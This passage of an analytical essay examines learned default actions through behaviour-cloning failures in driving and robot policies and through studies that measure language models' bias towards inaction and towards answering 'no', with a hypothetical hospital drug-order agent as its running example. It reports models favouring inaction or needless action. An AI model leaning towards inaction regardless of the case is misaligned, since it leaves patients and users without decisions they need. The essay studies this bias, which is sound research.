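Codevilla, López and colleagues found a fault of this kind in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and described it in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and controlled the steering, throttle and brake. It needed the speed to accelerate and brake at the right times. But cars stand still for a long time at red lights, so in nearly all the records with a speed of zero, the demonstrator was not using the throttle. The network learned to associate low speed with no throttle. As a result, it stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

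The researchers recorded the demonstrator's driving ten times a second, so a 30-second wait at a light produces 300 records at zero speed, of which perhaps only the last shows the demonstrator pressing the throttle. They trained the network to minimise the absolute difference between predicted and recorded controls, and the best single guess under that loss is the median. The median of 299 zeros and one press is zero, so a network that ignored the green light and went by speed alone would wait forever, yet be wrong on only one of those 300 records.

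Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and report that the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. Their explanation is that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add little variety.

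Their figures for timeouts are less uniform. Timeouts include inertia failures along with any other run in which the car ran out of time. On streets without traffic, the percentages were:

| Test conditions | 10 hours of data | 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% |

In the last row, the share of successful runs fell from 91% to 55%. More data therefore hurt performance badly in one unfamiliar setting but slightly reduced timeouts in another. A hospital that tested its default only on familiar wards could miss such a problem.

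In the new town and weather, the network trained on 100 hours of data stood still more often where it should have driven than the network trained on 10 hours. This was not caution, because it also crossed traffic lights on red more often, 78% of the time compared with 64%. A default that often leads to inaction can still fail to produce it in the cases that call for it.

To reduce the inertia problem, the researchers had the network predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. This encouraged it to use visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as a clear road or the colour of a traffic light. On empty streets in the new town, success rose from 66% to 90% in new weather, but only from 60% to 66% in familiar weather. With regular traffic in the new town and new weather, success rose by 2 percentage points. Some cars still got stuck after this change.

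The demonstrator in all these experiments was a program. A route planner chose its path, and a controller kept it at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed it to about 15 km/h in turns. It was given the exact position of every car and pedestrian, and stopped when a pedestrian was less than 5 metres away. It had nothing resembling a dislike of acting or a preference for standing still, so the inertia came from the copying. In the same way, a hospital could copy doctors who have no status-quo bias and still end up with a default that has one. Measuring the doctors' bias would not reveal this, so the designer would have to test the default itself.

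Chance in training also affected how ready the car was to move. Two networks trained on the same data with the same settings differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the examples. One crashed more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing threatened it. A designer who trains a default only once can't tell how much of its caution came from the demonstrators rather than the seed.

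Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the network reacted better to common models and colours of car than to rare ones. They give no figures, but they say it raises ethical questions. The program that the network learned to copy responded to other cars by distance, so a rare colour should not have changed its response. A learned default could similarly serve uncommon kinds of patients worse, even if the doctors in the records treated everyone equally well.

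### Remedies and what each one assumes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which cues matter. If an observation has $n$ factors and each may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. They trained one network that could act on any subset of the factors, ran it with different subsets, and moved towards those that earned more reward. On both control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of runs.

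The method assumes that the designer can run bad policies and score the results. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a hospital that tested candidate defaults on patients would cause the harm it was trying to prevent. The method also assumes that the input keeps the factors separate. When the researchers scrambled the inputs so that each number mixed several factors, the reward after 30 runs on one task fell from −137 to −145. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) drops that assumption but instead assumes that each part of the input always describes the same component of the scene.

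Where trial runs are too dangerous, the designer can ask an expert what to do in situations where the different subsets of factors lead to different actions. This worked with few questions on the two control tasks but was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of a policy's performance. With the minimum-probability imitator, by contrast, a shortcut that all its models shared would not trigger a question to the expert. A hospital could show doctors the same patient with different order histories and ask for a decision each time. Their answers could expose a shortcut that the copy had invented, but would still reflect any status-quo bias the doctors have.

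Masking hides a suspect cue during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists ChauffeurNet as an early driving system that randomly dropped the car's past motion. The designer has to know which cue to hide, and the copy must be able to act well without it. Codevilla's network needed the car's speed, and a hospital agent needs to know the current dose because the right change depends on it. Other methods mask objects or inputs at random, so the designer doesn't have to identify the misleading cue. Random masking helped in de Haan and colleagues' control tasks, but significantly less than experimenting did.

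Demonstrators can also provide a record of where they look. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. They then trained a network to focus on the parts of the image where people had looked. The method needs gaze data only during training. Their analysis assumes that nuisance variables do not affect a person's gaze, although they concede that even experts get distracted.

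In the games that displayed the previous action on screen, the method raised scores by 27% on average over plain behavioural cloning. Masking objects at random raised them by 11%, and using gaze to guide random masking raised them by 18%. Much of the loss remained, however. In Qbert, plain cloning scored about 8,650 without the displayed action and 3,600 with it, and the method raised the lower score only to 5,840. In driving, the method improved scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, but the researchers trained only one model per method. They also say they did not design it to stop a network from copying past actions, the form of causal confusion behind the inertia problem.

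In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) let people point out which features matter. A person teaching a robot arm to make coffee attaches markers to the relevant objects and explains the task in words. Without this help, if a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to reach beside the bowl and fail when the bowl is gone. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained with the markers and explanations did better than the alternatives, especially in new situations, and that teaching took less time overall. Their method assumes that people act only on the features they point out.

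That assumption is doubtful for the biases a learned default may inherit. A doctor explaining a decision would probably mention the patient's kidneys but not that a colleague had already prescribed the drug, even if that influenced the decision. Gaze data would mark the current order as relevant because doctors look at it, but wouldn't distinguish legitimate use of it from an unjustified preference for leaving it in place. Both methods can correct a copy that misunderstands the doctor, but they don't show whether the doctor's reasons were good.

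### How far newer models still show the fault

The 2019 networks were small and learned from a few simulated streets or simple games, so their results are weak evidence of how large the problem is today. Later work tests larger models, and the results depend on the kind of task.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) studied a driving model trained on many recordings of real traffic. They tested it in a simulator on 3,888 scenes and about 9,100 variants that kept the first second of driving but could change the destination. They then combined imitation with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress and penalised collisions.

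| | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goals, imitation | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Original goals, with reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Changed goals, imitation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Changed goals, with reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

When the goals changed, the researchers helped the imitation model by always picking the one of its six predicted paths that came nearest to the destination. It still arrived much less often. But "stuck" covers every car that did not arrive, collide or leave the road, so some of these cars may have driven safely to the wrong place. The figures show that the model adapts poorly to a new goal, but they are weaker evidence for inertia in the narrow sense.

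Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the stuck cars. With the original goals, arrivals rose by 7 percentage points, but collisions and departures from the road together rose from 16% to 42%. A designer who removes unjustified inaction from a default should therefore check what the agent does instead, because wrongly standing still in traffic may be less harmful than the movement that replaces it.

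Some evidence from robotics goes against the 2019 picture. *HAMLET* (2025) reports that adding memory consistently helped several vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that a recent type of robot policy often has the opposite fault and misses real connections between past and future actions. It addresses this by having the network predict past actions as well as future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that this remedy did not always help, and that part of the benefit came from freezing the image-processing component after training it on short histories.

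Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found instead that freezing this component made their policies substantially worse. They studied tasks that a robot can't do without memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change position in each run. Plain imitation with history failed less badly than earlier work had led them to expect, partly because their policies predicted long sequences of actions at once. The policy's error in tracking how many buttons it had pressed was 2.9 times as high on its own runs as on expert runs when it predicted 50 actions at once, and 7.2 times as high when it predicted 10.

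They then trained the network to report the number of buttons pressed, which the task requires it to remember. This improved its count on new expert demonstrations, but on its own runs the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. An extra prediction task had helped Codevilla's car, but here it strengthened the network's reliance on features that were reliable only in expert runs. Mark and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations that cover too few of the possible histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length and near-expert demonstrations include few mistakes and recoveries.

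One solution is to give the policy only a few key moments, which a vision-language model picks out of the history. On four tasks with real robots, this policy's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative. Someone has to specify in advance which events count as key moments. In a hospital, these might be test results, side effects and changes of dose. Such a list would omit the long run of days on which nobody changed anything, which is the cue that could teach a default to do nothing.

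Causal confusion also extends beyond memory. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) warns that robot policies may rely on the camera angle, background or lighting when these happen to accompany successful actions. A hospital default could similarly depend on the layout of one ward's forms and behave differently when a software update changes that layout.

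The most direct recent evidence of inertia comes from *MOON* (2026), which examined four models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers stopped each model when it strayed more than 2 metres from its route, then restarted it from the same place with and without its visual history. At these points, a program that knew the shortest path went straight only 1.9% of the time. The models went straight 48% of the time with their history and 11% without it. Clearing the history at these points raised eventual success from 14% to 29%, but clearing it while a model was still on its route lowered success from 76% to 48%.

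Once a model was lost, the content of the history hardly mattered. Shuffling the images, or replacing them with images from another scene, left nearly all of the harm in place, and even a history of pure noise caused more than half of it. *MOON* suggests that the mere presence and length of a history act as a cue to carry on. These models kept moving when they should have turned, so inertia in a copy can mean continuing an action as well as doing nothing. For example, a hospital agent that had raised a dose every day for a week might raise it again on the eighth day.

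The difference between being on and off the route matters because an agent needs its default most in unusual cases, where a history that improves the default's decisions on ordinary orders may make them worse. The designer should therefore test the default separately on orders where the models disagree. Removing the history only for those orders might help if the timing were right. *MOON* added a detector that cleared the history when a model seemed lost, and a trained policy that then took over. Together they raised overall success by 5 to 6 percentage points. When the detector's alarms were replaced by the same number of random ones, success fell below that of the unmodified model.

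## Tests of language models for a bias towards inaction

A designer who needs a default action could ask a language model for one. Language models also copy human behaviour. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote, which is behavioural cloning on a vast scale. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller set of material, so that they follow instructions and reply as a chatbot should. Most of the models tested lean towards inaction, sometimes more strongly than people do, but it is doubtful whether they inherited this bias from people.

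### A choice with the default reversed

A model that advises against an action may favour inaction, or it may only disfavour the action's outcome. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, distinguish these possibilities by posing each choice twice. In one of their examples, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. The model sees each version separately and must answer "yes" or "no".

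| Friend waiting: go ahead? | Friend about to act: stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies both times |
| No | Yes | The deer goes on suffering both times |
| No | No | The driver does nothing both times, with opposite outcomes |
| Yes | Yes | The driver steps in both times, with opposite outcomes |

A model that consistently favoured either outcome would answer the two questions differently, so Lee and colleagues count "no" twice as omission bias and "yes" twice as action bias. Their test depends on separating the driver's inaction from the absence of the outcome, which here means that nobody kills the deer. The two coincide only in the first version, because in the second the deer dies if the driver does nothing.

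The same test works for a hospital agent. In one version, a drug order runs until somebody cancels it, and in the other, it lapses unless somebody renews it. If the agent answers "no" to both "Will you cancel it?" and "Will you renew it?", a patient with the same kidney function and test results stays on the drug in the first version and comes off it in the second.

A count of double "no" answers can mislead by itself. A model that answered at random would give "no" twice in a quarter of the pairs, and "yes" twice in another quarter. Subtracting one share from the other gives the net lean towards inaction, which also equals

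$$\Pr(\text{no} \mid \text{waiting}) + \Pr(\text{no} \mid \text{about to act}) - 1.$$

This is zero for the random model, but half of its advice would change with the framing, so a model with no net lean can still be a poor source of defaults.

### Comparisons with people

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder put similar dilemmas to models and to people. They ran four studies, which they first released in 2024 as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

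The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or expose wrongdoing at work. The other nine set a person's own interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

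In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than the participants. According to Dolan, this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This matters because acting usually breaks a rule in the standard dilemmas, as Baron and Goodwin explained, so a model that only followed rules could seem to prefer inaction.

In the dilemmas about the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. But their altruism depended heavily on whether it required action, judging by figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. One dilemma concerned a job that the person hates but that helps many others. In such dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose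 it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

If a hospital tested a model biased towards inaction only on cases where continuing treatment helps the patient, the model would get a nearly perfect score. The hospital would learn little about what the model recommends when the patient needs treatment to be stopped or changed.

In the second study, Cheung and colleagues gave the models and 474 new participants reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also had a bias towards the word "no", which the participants did not share. 404 Media illustrates it with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call. The second answer contradicts the first and favours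 action, whereas in the deer example "no" meant inaction both times.

The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. The gap between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Dolan writes that people did not show the models' biases in these stories. If so, the models were not reproducing people's answers, and any reluctance they had came from another source or grew during training.

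These studies measured the advice models give, not how people respond to it. A learned default is a more direct concern because the agent may act on it without anyone reading it first.

### The bias in other models

Cheung and colleagues tested four models with a few dozen dilemmas. Lee and colleagues built a larger set from 680 ambiguous moral scenarios that other researchers had written. They had GPT-5 rewrite the scenarios as pairs like the one about the deer. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair in five roles: a utilitarian (who judges acts by their consequences), a Kantian (who judges them by universal rules), and followers of virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 scenarios in which at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

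They tested eight models in their main experiment and five more in an appendix. The net lean in the last column is the share of double "no" answers minus the share of double "yes" answers.

| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent | Net lean towards inaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 42.7 |
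| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.6 (appendix) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat (appendix) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (appendix) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 15.1 |
| Grok 4.3 (appendix) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 6.4 |
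| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o (appendix) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | −2.7 |

Omission bias, as Lee and colleagues define it, ranged from 0.063 to 0.550 across the eight models in the main experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also recommended intervening both times in almost a quarter of the scenarios, so a designer who picked it for its low omission bias would get a default that leans towards intervening. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o were close to balanced, and with 218 scenarios their small leans towards action could easily be due to chance.

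In each of three model families, the larger model had less omission bias. The drop was largest for Llama, where the rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. Lee and colleagues do not claim that this is a general law, since models in the same family can differ in training as well as size. The result still matters in practice for default actions, because hospitals may prefer small models that are cheap and can run on their own machines.

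The makers of these 13 models have since released stronger ones. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 show that the bias was not confined to the small or older models in the main experiment. But these results are weak evidence about current models, partly because the tested models had to answer with only "yes" or "no", while many recent models reason at length before they answer.

The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. Across the eight main models, the average was about 30% on the 218 selected scenarios, 17% on a random sample of all usable scenarios, and 12% on a sample of those not selected. The rate was higher on scenarios where the five characters disagreed more. The five additional models showed the same pattern at lower rates.

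This matters for default actions because an agent falls back on them in contested cases. If the bias also grows when predictions conflict, a test on ordinary prescriptions would understate it in the cases where it has the most influence. However, Lee and colleagues studied disagreement between moral theories, which a language model generated by playing philosophers. Nobody has used their method to show that conflicting predictions, such as those about how a patient's kidneys will respond, have the same effect.

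Lee and colleagues collected no human answers, so their rates don't show whether any of these models is more biased than people. Only Cheung and colleagues made that comparison, and they tested older models.

### Sensitivity to wording

Moral tests of language models are often unreliable because trivial changes to the question can change the answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated a test based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars with failed brakes. The model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", for example killing three pedestrians or killing three passengers. The test measures, among other preferences, whether the car should swerve or carry straight on, so it has sometimes served as evidence about inaction.

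Oh and Demberg tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 50,000 scenarios and obtained nearly the same results as the original study, including a preference for taking action. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost completely reversed. When they instead swapped the two numbered labels, it mostly chose "Case 1", whatever that case contained.

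Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios spread the features unevenly between the two labels. If "Case 2" more often involves swerving, a model that merely favours the second label will seem to favour swerving. When they balanced the scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several features and chose more or less at random.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the original test to 52 models, using the same prompts. They report that large open models matched human judgements more closely than small ones did, which resembles the effect of size on omission bias. But Oh and Demberg's objection applies to these prompts, so the resemblance deserves little weight. They also found that updates did not reliably bring models closer to human judgements. In the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whether people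 were obeying the law strongly affected who the model would spare, but in later versions it had almost no effect. Even if part of that change is an artefact of the wording, a hospital that builds its default on a company's model should retest it after each update.

Paired frames address part of the objection. A preference for one outcome cancels out because inaction leads to that outcome in only one version of each pair. A quirk in a single scenario also matters less among 218. But a preference for the word "yes" or "no" does not cancel out in the pairs that Lee and colleagues use, because "no" always means inaction. A model that answered "no" to every question would score 100% for omission bias, even if it only favoured the word.

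Separating the two requires questions where inaction is the "yes" answer, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" In a simple additive model, let $o$ be the pull towards inaction and $n$ the pull towards the word "no". After averaging over both versions of each dilemma,

$$\Pr(\text{inaction}) = \tfrac12 + o + n \ \text{ if inaction is "no"}, \qquad \tfrac12 + o - n \ \text{ if it is "yes"}.$$

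Suppose a model recommends inaction 80% of the time when that means answering "no" and 56% of the time when it means answering "yes". Then the omission bias $o$ is 18 percentage points and the bias towards "no" $n$ is 12. Someone who asked only the first kind of question would attribute the full 30 points above 50% to omission bias.

Cheung and colleagues varied the wording and found both a bias towards inaction and a bias towards answering "no", so their evidence that models favour inaction itself is stronger than Lee and colleagues'. The bias towards "no" that they measured is as large as many of the net leans in the table above. The two measures differ, but a bias towards "no" could well account for a good part of what Lee and colleagues found.

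Even a bias towards a word, rather than towards inaction, is a defect in a default action. A doctor would treat "Should this prescription change?" and "Should this prescription stay as it is?" as the same question. An agent with a strong bias towards "no" would leave prescriptions alone under the first wording and change them under the second, so the prompt's writer would unknowingly choose the default. A designer could replace "yes" and "no" with the options "keep" and "lower", but the options' labels and order may then matter, as they did with the cars. A safer check is to ask the question in several equivalent ways and send the prescription to a doctor if the answers conflict.

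### Prompts that reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that made the eight models reason before giving a final answer. The averages were:

| Prompt | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
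| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by more than half, and on average the answers no longer leaned towards either action or inaction. But pairs with two "yes" answers more than doubled, so the share of inconsistent pairs fell only from about 36% to 28%. Of the 517 pairs that initially showed omission bias and that the researchers could follow up, 270 became consistent, 174 did not change, and 73 switched to needless action.

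The averages hide large differences between models. Step-by-step reasoning cut Gemma-3-12B's double "no" answers from 55.0% to 9.6%, but its double "yes" answers rose by about half as much. Llama-3.1-70B's overall consistency fell from 84.4% to 74.8% because its action bias grew more than its omission bias shrank. Stating a principle first worked about as well as step-by-step reasoning for seven of the models on average, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6%.

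It seems odd that the worst prompt asked the model to imagine the reversed case that reveals the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happened because both harmful prompts ask for a tentative answer first, and the later reasoning may then justify that answer. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test whether moving the tentative answer to the end removed the harm.

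These results are further evidence that the prompt's wording affects the measured bias. Gemma-3-12B had an omission bias of 9.6% under one prompt and 81.2% under another, on the same scenarios. That difference is larger than the spread across all 13 models under the standard prompt. A measured rate therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, so a hospital would have to test its default with the exact instructions it plans to use.

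Reasoning models may also be more likely to recommend action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, over 1,000 requests for each dilemma. GPT-4o advised diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o never advised pushing a man in front of the trolley, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. But each dilemma had only one version, with intervention as the "yes" answer, so o1-mini's higher figures could reflect more weight on the number of deaths, less omission bias or a weaker tendency to answer "no".

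Needless action can be worse than needless inaction. When Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get stuck cars moving, many of the cars crashed. An agent that both cancels a patient's running order and renews the same patient's lapsing one is no more attentive to the patient than an agent that does neither. A designer who adopts one of these prompts should check how many of the double "no" answers it removed became consistent. A consistent answer may still be a bad one, and *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes this case more broadly.

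### Fine-tuning or pretraining

Language models inherit their bias towards inaction from people if they learned it from human text, but not if developers introduced it afterwards. In the second case, better demonstrators would not reduce it.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, one fine-tuned for chat, and Centaur, which was instead fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not.

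Centaur is the closest of the three to a learned default, because it was fine-tuned to reproduce people's recorded choices. It lacked the strong biases, which is encouraging for designers who want to clone human decisions. But it is one model from one family, and choices in psychology experiments are unlike a doctor's choices on a ward.

The comparison shows that the bias became visible in this model family after chat training, but not whether the training created the bias or brought out an existing one. Pretrained models are not built to answer questions, and if their answers are close to random, any bias will be hard to detect.

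Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, running each combination three times with different random seeds. Models fine-tuned on the same instructions should have similar biases if the biases come from fine-tuning, while models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

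Itzhak and colleagues scored every model on 32 biases. Thirty came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 30,000 tests set mostly in business, where the model plays a manager. Each test compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to one containing a feature that tends to mislead people. The models grouped more clearly by pretraining than by instructions. On a standard measure of how well groups separate (from −1 to 1), grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

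Their conclusion is that biases originate mainly in pretraining. But 0.104 is a weak separation, and it concerns the whole pattern of 32 biases. Omission bias is not among them. The nearest is status-quo bias, and its scores tell a different story. Positive numbers mean that the model favours the existing option more than it otherwise would:

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2, three seeds | Tuned on Flan, three seeds |
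|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 |
| T5-11B | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

On average, changing the pretrained model shifts the score by about 0.20, and changing the instructions shifts it by about 0.22. Changing only the seed can shift it by 0.80. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show where the bias that matters most to a default comes from. The widely used Flan-T5 model has the same starting point as the three models that Itzhak and colleagues trained to approximate it, and a fuller version of the same instructions. It scored 0.86, while those three averaged 0.19.

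The seed had a similar effect on Codevilla and colleagues' two cars. A hospital that finds a preference for existing prescriptions in its fine-tuned model could train several more copies with different seeds. If the preference appears in some copies and is absent or reversed in others, it probably did not come from the doctors.

The two accounts of where the bias comes from conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cheung and colleagues measured omission bias and the bias towards answering "no" before and after a company's chat training. Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 other biases after fine-tuning on written instructions and answers. Their controlled experiment did not include training on people's ratings of a model's replies, which is a common part of making a chatbot. Both results could also be right about the same bias. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, created by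 pretraining, from an observed bias, which appears in the model's answers. Chat training could bring out an inclination to inaction that the pretrained model had but rarely expressed. Testing this would mean repeating Itzhak and colleagues' swap experiment with paired dilemmas and with training on people's ratings included.

Even if fine-tuning is the source of the biases, they may still come from people's views of how a chatbot should behave. Maier told Dolan that the biases arose from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour. People who rate replies judge what an assistant should say, which can differ from what they would do themselves. A doctor who would readily stop a patient's drug might still give a higher rating to a chatbot that advises staying on it and seeing a specialist. A model trained on that doctor's ratings would have a stronger bias towards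 inaction than one trained on the doctor's prescriptions.

When a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on its own records, the resulting agent's reluctance to act could come from the doctors or from the original model. Where records are plentiful, the doctors' habits may replace the chat model's. In rare cases, where the agent depends most on its default, the chat model's reluctance could survive and look as if it came from the doctors. To check, the designer could give the doctors and the agent two versions of the same orders, with the default reversed in the second. If the doctors' decisions stay the same and the agent's follow the default, the agent did not learn that habit from the doctors.

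## Surveys of whose habits and values a model reflects

Even a default learned from doctors reflects only the doctors in the records and the patients they treated. Most of the records may come from one place, whose customs then dominate the default. The doctors may also have treated some patients worse than others, which can happen even when every hospital is fairly represented. Adding records from other hospitals can dilute a local custom, but it can't correct unequal treatment that those hospitals share.

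### How one custom becomes everyone's default

Suppose a hospital group pools 1,000 orders for sleeping pills that patients began taking after an operation. Northern hospitals supplied 800 of the orders and southern hospitals 200. Northern doctors leave 90% of these orders running and southern doctors stop 90% of them, and both customs are medically reasonable. A copy that doesn't know where an order comes from leaves it running with probability

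$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The table shows how often three kinds of default would match a local doctor's decision:

| Default | North | South | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most likely action | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Sample from the learned probabilities | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Learn a separate default for each region | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A designer who tested the most common action as the default on a random sample of the records would see 74% agreement and might be satisfied, even though that default goes against local practice for nine in ten southern patients. Sampling the default from the recorded actions instead spreads the mismatch across both regions and follows neither region's custom.

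A model that always takes the most likely action can exaggerate unequal treatment by the people it copies. Suppose that doctors everywhere raise the dose of a painkiller for 60% of patients in one group who report severe pain, but for only 40% of equally ill patients in another group. If the model's inputs include each patient's group, it raises the dose for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If they don't, it treats everyone alike, but the treatment depends on which group is larger. When the first group makes up 70% of patients, doctors raise the dose for 54% of patients overall, so the model raises it for everyone. When the first group makes up 30%, the overall rate is 46% and the model raises the dose for nobody.

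### Acting and not acting in different countries

Customs about whether to intervene at all are the most relevant to a default, and the Moral Machine, the source of the test that Oh and Demberg criticised, measured one of them in people. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.6 million decisions from visitors to a website in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The website varied at random which group would survive if the car stayed on course, so the researchers could separate a liking for inaction from a liking for one of the groups. Their measure is a difference between two probabilities:

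$$\Delta P = \Pr(\text{choose to save a group} \mid \text{staying on course saves it}) - \Pr(\text{choose to save a group} \mid \text{swerving saves it}).$$

A positive value means people favour inaction. The worldwide value was positive but small, and Awad and colleagues thought it too weak to matter much for policy. The corresponding value for saving young people over old ones was 0.49.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences. They found a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one made up of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Of the nine preferences they measured, including one for inaction, only those for saving pedestrians and for saving people who obey the law were about equally strong in all three clusters.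 House of Ethics' *The Cultural Basis of Ethical Choices* interprets the results as showing that the Western cluster leans towards inaction. The researchers standardised the scores before comparing clusters, so the comparison shows which cluster leans further towards inaction but not whether the gap is large enough to change many decisions.

Larger differences appeared when visitors to the same website answered the trolley problem. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five. If the side track looped back, so that the one worker's body had to stop the trolley, 72% would divert it, and 51% would push a large man off a bridge to stop it. People in every country ranked the three versions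 in the same order, but willingness to act was higher where people can easily form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for the simple diversion.

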